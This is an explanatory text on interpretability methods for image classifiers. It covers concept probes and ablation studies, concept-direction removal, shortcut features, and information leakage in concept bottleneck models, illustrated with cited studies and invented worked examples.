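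In a network that estimates a person's age, ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to other concepts. A probe ranked employment status highest after age. Rane and colleagues tested whether the output still depended on each of eight highly ranked concepts after accounting for age and the other seven. They found that it did for three, which were ICON's top three after age and did not include employment status.

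About 22% of that network's output remained unexplained. This share may come from concepts missing from the table or from concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. In Su and Zhang's example of a layer that stores only M², ICON would find no contribution from M and count the whole layer as unexplained. ICON also can't identify a missing concept. Because it uses correlations, not interventions, Rane and colleagues recommend checking its findings with further tests.

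### What failed and successful probes support

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe couldn't recover the concept from this layer with these examples. The concept may be encoded nonlinearly or in another layer, or there may be too few training images. The negative examples may also be badly chosen, as in the melanoma study.

When a probe fails to find a concept, the auditor can check the result by training the same kind of probe, on the same number of images, for a concept of similar size and difficulty that the layer is known to contain. If the second probe succeeds, the first probe's failure is reasonable evidence that the layer doesn't encode the first concept linearly. If the first concept is one of the network's own labels, the auditor can also probe the last layer before the scores. If the network predicts the label well but the probe fails there, the probe is at fault.

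A successful probe shows that the layer linearly encodes something that distinguishes the two groups of images. If the probe does better on the trained network than on an untrained one, this suggests that training made that information easier to decode. Good results on hard negatives and on images that separate the concept from its usual companions make it more likely that the information concerns the concept itself, but these tests cover only the companions the auditor thought of. If the evidence also falls inside the object's outline, the direction is probably grounded, though it could still encode the object's texture instead of its shape.

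A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found. In Yoshida and colleagues' study, probes recovered the direction of an arrow in a diagram from the model's activations with above-chance accuracy. But when asked about the arrow, the model was right only 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing the units or the direction in activation space that the probe identified.

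## Removing features to test whether the network uses them

Researchers test whether a network relies on a feature by removing the feature and seeing which predictions change, a method known as ablation. Ablation overwrites activations inside the network, whereas the removal tests described earlier erased an object from the photograph.

### How to ablate a feature

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose what to remove. It can be one channel, a group of channels (such as the ten that best match *keyboard* in Network Dissection) or a direction, such as a CAV.
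2. Overwrite it with zero, with its average over many images, or with its values from another image. Leave all the weights as they are, and don't retrain.
3. Run the rest of the network on held-out images and record the loss in accuracy for every label.
4. Do the same with random groups of equal size.

The choice of replacement value matters. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed more and more channels from an 11-layer CNN and found that replacing them with their averages did more damage than replacing them with zero. This is probably because many channels output zero wherever their pattern is absent, so later layers often receive zeros but may rarely receive a channel's average. Values from a matched image, such as the same room without the monitor, are more natural, but someone has to create that image.

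The next table shows invented results for a network with 20 labels and 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. An auditor removed ten channels that match *keyboard*, and then 100 random groups of ten. The first two columns of figures show balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50. The other columns show the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Label | Intact | Keyboard channels removed | Loss | Average loss, random groups | Largest loss, random groups |
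|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 92 | 61 | 31 | 1 | 4 |
| Mouse | 88 | 70 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| Monitor | 94 | 78 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Sofa | 93 | 92 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Plant | 90 | 89 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average of all 20 | 90 | 86 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Removing these ten channels lowered the *keyboard* score by 31 points, while removing a random group lowered it by at most four, so the network depends on these channels for *keyboard* far more than on ten random ones. *Sofa* and *plant* lost no more than they did with random groups, so the removal didn't simply break the network. But *mouse* and *monitor* also lost a lot. The channels may respond to something that all office equipment shares, or the network may treat a keyboard as evidence of a mouse, and the table isn't enough to tell which. Averaging over all labels would have hidden most of these differences between labels.

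The auditor should also record the scores. If a keyboard's score falls from 4 to 1, the answer is still "present" and accuracy doesn't change, even though the network has lost most of its evidence.

### When two channels do the same job

Suppose two channels, a and b, each output 1 when a photograph shows a keyboard and 0 when it doesn't. The network's keyboard score is Y = a + b − 0.5, and a score above zero means "present".

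| Channels removed | Y with a keyboard | Y without | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| a | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| b | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.5 | 50% |

The network uses both channels, and it never reports a keyboard when both are removed. But an auditor who removed one channel at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that it uses neither. The auditor could notice the mistake by checking the scores, because removing either channel lowers Y from 1.5 to 0.5. If the network took the larger of the two channels, so that Y = max(a, b) − 0.5, removing either one would change neither the score nor the accuracy.

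With 512 channels, testing all 130,816 pairs is feasible, but testing every group of ten is not. A common shortcut is a greedy search, which removes one channel at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal does the most further damage. This search could miss a and b in the second network, because removing either one alone does no damage.

Dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, may encourage this kind of redundancy because, as Morcos and colleagues point out, copying information to several units would protect a network against it. To test this, they trained networks with dropout to memorize random labels for handwritten digits, then removed units. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off, and then accuracy fell quickly, as one would expect if the networks had made just enough copies to withstand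 dropout.

### Are the most selective units the most important?

Early ablation studies asked whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the ones that matter. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly a unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activity on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on one class and 1 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1.

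Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured the network's overall loss on test images. In the 11-layer CNN, selective channels tended to matter less than others (a correlation of −0.43), mainly because of the early layers. In the later layers, selectivity was unrelated to importance. In a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

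However, the drop in overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a specialized unit does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the drop for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place, removing a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the *waterfall* class by 50 points, but a drop of that size in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.14 points.

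For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points. With 365 classes, the largest drop will be fairly big by chance, so this figure needs a comparison. When Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of channels instead, the largest drops were smaller. They also searched greedily for the channels that mattered most to each class. Removing the top five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels made almost no difference.

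A channel's concept scores also helped predict which class its removal would damage most. Zhou and colleagues fitted a classifier to the concept scores of channels in three networks and tested it on two others. The classifier identified the most damaged of the 365 classes 38.7% of the time.

Selectivity is a weaker guide to a unit's importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest effect of removing it on any class. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) note in *Selectivity considered harmful* that the class that suffers isn't always the one the unit responds to most strongly. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units were important for most classes,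 some for a few and some for none.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested whether a small group of channels was enough to recognize a class. They used VGG-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers, again trained on 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer by how much each mattered for a class on the training images, then tested groups on other images, because using the same images for both would have exaggerated the damage from removing channels. The four most important channels for *ski resort* responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

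| Channels removed | Ski resort against all other classes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 channels almost destroyed the network's ability to recognize ski resorts and barely affected anything else. Keeping only those 20 had nearly the opposite effect. The pattern held on average across the 365 classes, so the network seems to rely on a small group of channels for each class.

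These networks choose one class out of many, so a class can also lose accuracy because removing a feature raised another class's score. A multi-label network scores each label separately, which makes the losses in accuracy easier to interpret.

Training also affects the results. Zhou and colleagues found that applying dropout to the channels of the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage from removing any one of them, while single channels in the preceding layer became more important. Morcos and colleagues found that networks that had memorized random labels were more sensitive to ablation than those trained on real labels. Heavy damage from removing a few units therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned a concept.

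Ablation also doesn't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. According to a summary by Facebook AI (2020), reducing selectivity had little effect on performance and sometimes improved it, while increasing selectivity made performance significantly worse. Selective units may still help early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing them did more damage in early epochs than in later ones.

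### Comparing probes with ablation

*Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of whether the features that can be decoded from a network are the ones it uses. The study covered four CNNs trained on ImageNet, with 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

For each class, they calculated every unit's average activity on images of that class and on images of other classes. The difference between the two averages was the unit's selectivity for the class, and the overall level of the two was its magnitude. Unlike the selectivity measure of Morcos and colleagues, this one is negative when a unit responds less to the class than to others. They split each layer's units into four groups by selectivity, then split each of those into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

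They tested each group in two ways. First, they trained a linear probe to identify the class from that group's activations alone. Second, they set all of the group's activations to zero and measured the rank deficit, which is how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. For example, if the correct class was *junco*, a small bird, and it fell from first to 41st, the rank deficit was 40.

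The two tests often picked out different groups. Probes did best on the groups most selective for the class and on those most selective against it, but removing the groups selective against the class had no effect on the network's ability to identify it. In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active caused the largest deficits, usually far larger than those from removing neighbouring groups. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing other groups also caused deficits. The size of the deficits varied widely. Removing the most selective and active group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered *bookcase* by nearly 300 places, while no group lowered *junco* by more than 60.

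Part of the mismatch follows from how the two tests work. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 on every photograph of a junco and 2 on every other photograph. A probe can identify juncos perfectly by giving this unit a negative weight. But setting the unit to zero changes nothing on photographs of juncos, because it is already zero. The removal might make the network classify other photographs as juncos, but Hayne and colleagues measured the effect only on images of the target class. Replacing the unit's activity with its average would have been a stronger test.

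The size of a unit's activation matters for a similar reason. A unit that outputs 0.02 for juncos and 0 for everything else is as useful to a probe as one with larger outputs, because the probe can rescale the activation. The network's own weights are fixed, and if they are of ordinary size, losing 0.02 will hardly change the answer. Redundancy may also explain some of the mismatch, since other groups may contain the same information.

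So the study shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much damage removing the same units will do, but not that all the highly decodable groups are useless to the network. It covers only classes, not features such as textures or parts, and Hayne and colleagues chose the grid size by hand. It also suggests improving the fourth step of the procedure by matching the random groups to the chosen group in average activity as well as size. Otherwise a very active group may look special only because removing it changes more.

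### Removing a concept direction

If a concept is spread over many channels, an auditor can remove its direction instead. Let z be a layer's activations for an image and v the concept's CAV, scaled to length 1. The removal is

z′ = z − (v·z)v

After direction v is removed, v·z′ is zero for every image, so a probe that uses v can no longer tell the images apart. A different probe might still detect the concept, so the usual method, null-space projection, trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats this many times. If the network then predicts a label less accurately, the auditor concludes that the network was using the concept.

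Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that this conclusion is unsafe, because the probe's direction can include features of the main task. They prove that this can happen even when the concept has its own features, separate from the task's, from which a probe could predict the concept perfectly.

Suppose that, in the invented example of room photographs, a layer holds just two numbers. One, t, is evidence of a keyboard, and the other, c, is evidence of a monitor. The network reports a keyboard whenever t is above zero and ignores c. An auditor who suspects that the network relies on monitors trains a probe for *monitor* and removes the probe's direction from the layer.

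| Photograph shows | Number | (t, c) before | (t, c) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and monitor | 90 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Neither | 855 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Monitor only | 45 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Keyboard only | 10 | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe could identify monitors perfectly from c alone, and its boundary would lie at a distance of 1 from the nearest photographs. But a probe that gives t and c equal weight also makes no mistakes, and its boundary lies √2 (about 1.41) from all four kinds of photograph. A logistic probe trained for long enough tends towards the boundary with the widest gap, so it ends up giving t and c equal weight.

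Removing that direction replaces t with (t − c)/2 and c with (c − t)/2. Both values become zero in the 945 photographs with both objects or neither. The network's recall on keyboards falls from 100% to 10%, and the auditor wrongly concludes that it relied on monitors. Yet the new c still shows which object is present in the 55 photographs with only one. The keyboard evidence now also depends on the original c, so the network responds to monitors, which it previously ignored. A second round would remove the only remaining direction and leave zeros everywhere.

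Kumar and colleagues found the same failures in practice, in text models rather than CNNs. They trained classifiers only on examples where a given concept had a single value, so the classifiers did not use the concept and removing it should not have affected them. When the task was to spot contradictions between sentences and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never", repeated removal reduced the classifier to chance accuracy at every level of correlation they tried except zero. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In a test with generated sentences, when the classifier's accuracy began to drop, it depended more on the concept than it had before any removal.

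The proof applies to the activations of any frozen network, so the problem can also arise in CNNs. Lovering and Pavlick had the opposite problem with their CNNs: the predictions survived the removal, and it was unclear whether nonlinear traces of the concept were responsible. Whether accuracy drops after a direction is removed is therefore weak evidence of whether the network used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues suggest two checks. One is to apply the removal method to a network known not to use the concept and confirm that nothing changes. The other is to measure accuracy on the exceptions, meaning the examples where the concept and the label disagree, and compare it with that of a clean network:

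spuriousness = |1 − A/A*|

Here A is the tested network's accuracy on the exceptions, and A* is the clean network's. If the tested network were right on 60% of the 55 photographs with only one object, and the clean network on 90%, the score would be 0.33. A score of zero means the two networks are equally accurate on the exceptions.

### Shortcut features in CNNs

Ablation can also help locate a known shortcut. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained an 18-layer CNN to tell benign from malignant skin lesions. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 47% of the benign training photographs and none of the malignant ones. The network recognized 57% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 37% when Le and colleagues inserted one.

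They computed a patch score for each unit in the last layer before the output. This score is the share of the unit's heatmap that fell on the patch, averaged over 50 images. They then compared several ways of correcting the network. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of diagnosis and patch.

| Version | Worst-group accuracy | Average patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 0.40 |
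| Units with a patch score above 0.7 removed | 40% | – |
| Final layer retrained on balanced groups | 71% | 0.39 |
| Connections pruned throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

Removing the most obvious patch units produced a gain of only three points, which is hard to interpret without a comparison with removing random units. Many other units responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others, so the shortcut was probably spread among them. Retraining the final layer nearly doubled the worst-group accuracy, although the units still in use focused on the patch about as much as before. A network can therefore rely much less on a shortcut while keeping the features that detect it.

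Le and colleagues also tried to remove everything that encoded the patch. They removed 80% of the network's weights, learning which to keep from training images that excluded benign lesions with patches. The network then performed almost equally well with and without a patch, but its accuracy on malignant lesions without one fell from 57% to about 49%. They conclude that the removed weights also carried information about malignancy. However, choosing the weights is itself a kind of training and can change how often the network gives each answer. When they instead excluded benign lesions without patches, accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%, while accuracy on malignant lesions without patches rose to 87%. These changes seem at least partly due to the network answering "malignant" more often.

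In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) compare networks to distinguish encoding a shortcut from relying on it. They searched a network trained with a shortcut for visual patterns that might carry it, then looked for the same patterns in a network trained without the shortcut. The second network also contained these patterns, and they were still distinguishable from one another. They became predictive again when the test images restored the link between the shortcut and the label. In targeted interventions, weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions relied on them.

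The place where an auditor intervenes matters too. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took pairs of images that differed only in one cue, such as the background behind a bird. At one layer after another, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the image without the cue, and measured how much of the cue's effect disappeared:

W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

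If the score is 5 with the cue, 2 without it and 2.6 after the replacement, W is 0.8, meaning the replacement undid 80% of the cue's effect. In the early layers of a 50-layer CNN, replacing the activations usually undid most of the effect. For 91% of the image pairs in a set of birds on land and water backgrounds, W eventually dropped to a low value and stayed there, typically about 61% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other positions. Wang and Lu kept only cues whose removal from the image changed the score, so a low W in a late layer didn't mean that the network ignored the cue. Because the cue's influence spreads, an auditor who overwrites one region of a late feature map could easily miss a shortcut.

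Transformers show a similar mismatch between decoding and use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that was trained to count simple shapes and keeps a separate set of activations for each image patch. In the middle layers, copying an object's activations from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly from such activations. In the last layers, probes recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

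### A feature can matter without meaning its name

An ablation with enough controls can show that a network relies on a group of channels to predict a label, but not that those channels encode the concept the label names. For example, the channels that were most important for predicting *ski resort* detect snow, mountains, houses and trees rather than ski resorts themselves.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, trained CNNs to recognize blond hair in CelebA, using training data in which hair colour was strongly linked to gender. They then looked for directions in the activations that seemed to drive the network's mistakes, without using the gender labels. Suppressing these directions raised accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender by up to 10.4 points, so the directions clearly affected the network's predictions. However, their correlation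 with the gender labels averaged only 0.16 where it was statistically significant, and none exceeded 0.4, so they may encode something narrower than gender, or parts of several attributes.

A large drop in accuracy after a feature is removed can mislead an auditor about what the feature encodes. The invented monitor detector reports a keyboard whenever it detects a monitor. Removing its monitor channel lowers balanced accuracy on *keyboard* from 92.5% to 50%, a bigger loss than in the table at the start of this section. An auditor who had named the channel "keyboard" because it predicts that label so well would take the drop as confirmation of the name.

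Breaking the loss down by co-occurrence group shows the mistake. The next table gives the number of photographs that the network classifies as containing a keyboard, before and after removing one channel.

| Photograph shows | Number | Monitor channel removed | Keyboard channel removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and monitor | 90 | 90 → 0 | 90 → 0 |
| Keyboard only | 10 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
| Monitor only | 45 | 45 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
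| Neither | 855 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The last column describes a different network, whose only relevant channel detects keyboards perfectly. In both networks, removing the channel eliminates every correct "keyboard" answer among the 90 photographs with both objects. The results differ only for the 55 photographs that show one object without the other. An auditor with too few of these can make more by erasing monitors from photographs of desks, then check whether the channel still responds to the keyboard and whether removing the channel still changes the answer.

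## Networks trained on a layer of named concepts

Engineers can assign a concept to a specific output before training a network, instead of searching for the concept afterward. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), a concept-based model like those that Bortolotti and colleagues studied, has a concept layer with one output for each named concept, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. People label the training images with these concepts as well as with the final label. The network computes the final label from the concept scores alone, so researchers don't need an ablation to show that it relies on them. But even accurate concept scores may carry information besides the concepts, and they may depend on the wrong parts of the image.

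### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 with three training schemes. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues compared the schemes in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). In all three, a function g turns an image x into concept scores, and a function f turns the scores into the final label. The true concept values are c and the true label is y.

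- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true values c. The two parts first work together when the network is in use.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to the scores g(x).
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising this sum over the training images:

Σ [L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_c(g(x), c)]

L_y is the penalty for errors in the final label, L_c is the penalty for errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. Errors in the final label change g only in joint training. If a slightly wrong bone-spur score would help f predict the label, joint training can reduce L_y by increasing L_c, and when λ is low, that increase adds little to the total penalty.

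The result is leakage, meaning that the concept scores carry information about the final label beyond what the concept labels contain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that an output can predict a concept while also encoding other information.

The design also lets people correct concept scores by hand. If a radiologist sees a bone spur that the network missed, she can set that score to 1 and have f recompute the final label. If f uses the concepts as people understand them, these corrections should usually improve its answers. Leakage can prevent that improvement, because overwriting a score also erases any other information the score carried.

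### Knee X-rays with one concept at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for leakage in 36,369 knee X-rays. The label was a grade for osteoarthritis severity, and the concepts were ten features that doctors use to assign it. They trained networks with only one of the ten concepts in the concept layer, and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value instead of the X-ray. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted grade (lower is better).

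| Predictor | One concept, range over the ten | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint network's worst result from a single concept score is better than the best result from a single true concept value. A score that contained only the concept could not have done this, so the joint network's score must have carried other information about the grade. It carried so much that adding nine more concepts hardly reduced the error. The difference is clearest for the tenth concept, whose true value gave an error of 0.80, among the highest, while the joint network's score for it gave 0.44, the lowest of all.

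The comparison works because a single concept predicts the grade so poorly. With all ten concepts, the true values predict the grade far better than any network's scores do, so errors in predicting the concepts would hide any leakage.

Margeloiu and colleagues regard the sequential and independent networks as similar to the predictor with true values, and suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. However, the sequential network's error was equal to or below that of the true value for all ten concepts, even though sequential training does not train g to encode information about the grade. The differences are mostly small.

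### How an accurate score can carry extra information

The invented photographs of rooms show how leakage can arise without joint training. Suppose the final label is *office*, a room is an office exactly when it has a monitor, and *keyboard* is the only named concept. A network trained only to detect keyboards might give these scores:

| Photograph shows | Number | Office | Keyboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
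| Keyboard and monitor | 90 | yes | 0.95 |
| Keyboard only | 10 | no | 0.70 |
| Monitor only | 45 | yes | 0.30 |
| Neither | 855 | no | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, g labels keyboards correctly in every photograph. The true keyboard label matches *office* in 94.5% of the photographs, but if f predicts "office" whenever the keyboard score is above 0.2, it is correct in 99%. The score is higher near a monitor because monitors make keyboards more likely. f can use that difference even though g was never trained on office labels. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove this extra information and reduce f's accuracy to 94.5%.

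Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this effect with handwritten digits. The final label was whether a digit was even or odd, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image. With the true concept values as input, f could therefore do no better than chance, which was 50%. After sequential training, however, f reached 69% accuracy using the concept scores.

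A soft score can take any value between 0 and 1. It reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it contains information about the image even when the answer is obvious. In this experiment, the score for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images' pixels varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

The concepts don't even have to mean anything. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and used the side each image fell on as a "concept". They then predicted whether a digit was odd or even, using either the true yes-or-no values of these concepts (hard) or a network's scores for them (soft).

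| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores gave higher accuracy each time, but a hundred meaningless hard values also gave accuracy well above the 50% expected from guessing. So if f predicts a label accurately from many concepts, this is weak evidence that the concepts' meanings are relevant to the label, even when the scores are hard. These networks were small and fully connected, not convolutional, but the explanation applies to any network with soft scores.

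Leaving out a concept makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that was true when at least two were present. A network that received the true values of only two concepts was 75% accurate, as expected, since the two values agree and settle the label half the time, and otherwise the network has to guess the third. But jointly trained CBMs with the same two named concepts were more than 90% accurate at low values of λ. Each of the two concept scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

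Adding an unlabelled output for the missing concept didn't reliably help, because that output often didn't encode the concept. A method that removes correlations between outputs didn't reliably help either. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, like M and M² in Su and Zhang's example.

### Shuffled labels and exchanged scores

One test for leakage is to make the concept labels meaningless and retrain. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) gave each training image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image and left the final labels unchanged. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and correlations with one another but contain no information about the image. If a network can predict the final label only through what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance.

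Park ran the test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, where chance is 1%. The accuracy of a CBM with hard scores fell from 62.0% to 1.0%. A model that represents dependencies between concepts with a normal distribution scored 5.0%. In a label-free CBM, a language model writes the list of concepts, an image-text model called CLIP supplies the training targets, and f reads continuous activations. This model still scored 65.3%, about the same as the 64.8% it reached with its proper concepts, so the names of its concepts evidently had almost no effect on its accuracy.

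Correcting the concept scores gave further evidence of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, Park replaced 50 of the 143 scores with values based on the reference labels. The hard CBM's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.3%, while the label-free CBM's fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. The correction itself may have caused part of that fall, since a continuous activation has no obvious "true" value to insert.

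Passing the shuffled-label test is weaker evidence than failing it. With shuffled labels, the best prediction for every image is how common each concept is, so a hard CBM probably gives all images the same concept predictions, and f receives no information about the image. With the real labels, the same design could still learn to predict a keyboard whenever it detects a monitor. The test examines a retrained network, so it can't reveal a proxy that the original network learned from real correlations.

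Another approach is to replace a network's concept scores, either with another network's scores or with human labels. An Alignment Forum post, *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, describes experiments with CBMs that predict bird species from 109 attributes. The attribute labels came from individual annotators and were noisy. Joint networks identified about 70% of the test birds and sequential ones about 40%. When the experimenter replaced all the concept scores with human labels, joint networks fell to about 15% and sequential ones to about 30%. Noise in the labels can explain why both fell, but the much larger fall for joint networks suggests that their scores had carried a lot of information beyond the named attributes.

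One joint network's f worked almost as well with scores from a separately trained joint network, although the experimenter had expected each network to encode this information in its own way. Both networks had started from the same pretrained layers, and only the layers added for concepts and species had different random starts. The exchange failed between networks trained entirely from scratch, though these were also much less accurate. It also failed when the networks' values of λ were very different.

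Separately trained networks can therefore agree on leaked information as well as on a proxy. The leaked information tended to be in the scores for rare attributes, which have room for it because they normally vary little. Surprisingly, the f of a sequential network did better with a joint network's scores than with the scores it was trained on. The joint network had apparently learned to turn concepts on when they helped to identify the species, in a way that an ordinary f could already use. Freezing f while training g would therefore not prevent leakage.

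### Which part of the image drives a concept score

A CBM can also predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs on the CUB bird photographs and made saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how strongly each part of an image affects a concept's score. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour missed the leg, even though the networks predicted the concepts correctly. This happened with both independent and joint training, so leakage from the final label can't be the only cause. A simpler explanation is that CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so the rest of the bird is good evidence for its wing pattern.

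Margeloiu and colleagues doubt that existing saliency methods suit CBMs, so these maps are only suggestive. Raman, Heo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the same idea by blacking out either the image region relevant to a concept or the region of a different concept, then measuring how much the first concept's score changed. If the score depends on the relevant region, covering that region should change it far more than covering the other.

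In everyday scenes from COCO, with ten objects as the concepts, covering an object changed its score only about 5% more than covering another object did. In the bird photographs, there was almost no difference. The COCO result is more convincing because the bird measure averages over every attribute of a body part, including the many that are absent, and covering a beak can't do much to a "blue beak" score that is already near zero. The black patches used to cover things also look unnatural and may disturb scores wherever they are placed.

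Raman and colleagues then removed the correlations between concepts. They generated images of triangles and squares in fixed positions, with each shape chosen independently, and searched for changes elsewhere in the image that would alter a concept score. They could change the network's answer in at least 40% of cases, and more often in deeper networks. Because the search could alter the other pixels without limit, this shows only that the networks were sensitive to irrelevant regions. They may not have used those regions on ordinary images. In a more natural test, the researchers changed only the other shapes. Networks became insensitive to these changes only after training on about three quarters of the possible combinations of shapes.

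Raman and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of predicting one concept from others that are correlated with it. Suppose a network already knows some concepts perfectly, and s facts about them each predict a further concept with a probability of at least 1 − α. If each fact holds in at least a share β of the images, some predictor can use those facts alone and have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

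The second term is the chance that none of the facts holds, if they occur independently. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten such facts, the bound is about 0.08. A network could then be 92% accurate on a bird's leg colour using only the rest of the bird. (Facts that always occur together would help much less.)

Independent training didn't solve the problem in the generated images. Giving extra weight to images that contain only one of two correlated concepts didn't make the networks respond more to the relevant region either. Removing small weights helped only in small networks. Raman and colleagues suggest training with annotations of each concept's location, so that its score can depend only on pixels there.

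### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks *scales*, even perfect scores for everything on it may not be enough to identify a reptile. A network without leakage then loses accuracy, and few people will choose a much less accurate network just to get concept scores free of leakage.

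Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the extra part of the representation, R, holds whatever the image reveals about the label Y that the named concepts C do not:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here X is the image, and I(Y; R | C) is the information that R gives about Y when C is known. The second condition, localisation, requires the label-relevant information about each named concept to lie in the part of the representation that a correction overwrites. A user can then correct the concept without destroying the rest.

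To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty to joint training for errors in the final label when all the concept scores are replaced with their true values. This trains f to give good answers when the concepts are correct. The main experiment used bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One network had 500 unlabelled outputs beside its 22 concept scores, and it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without the extra outputs. Its concept scores were almost as accurate, with an average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939, and corrections improved its answers. The penalty also improved several leaky designs that corrections had barely helped or had made worse, including concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one.

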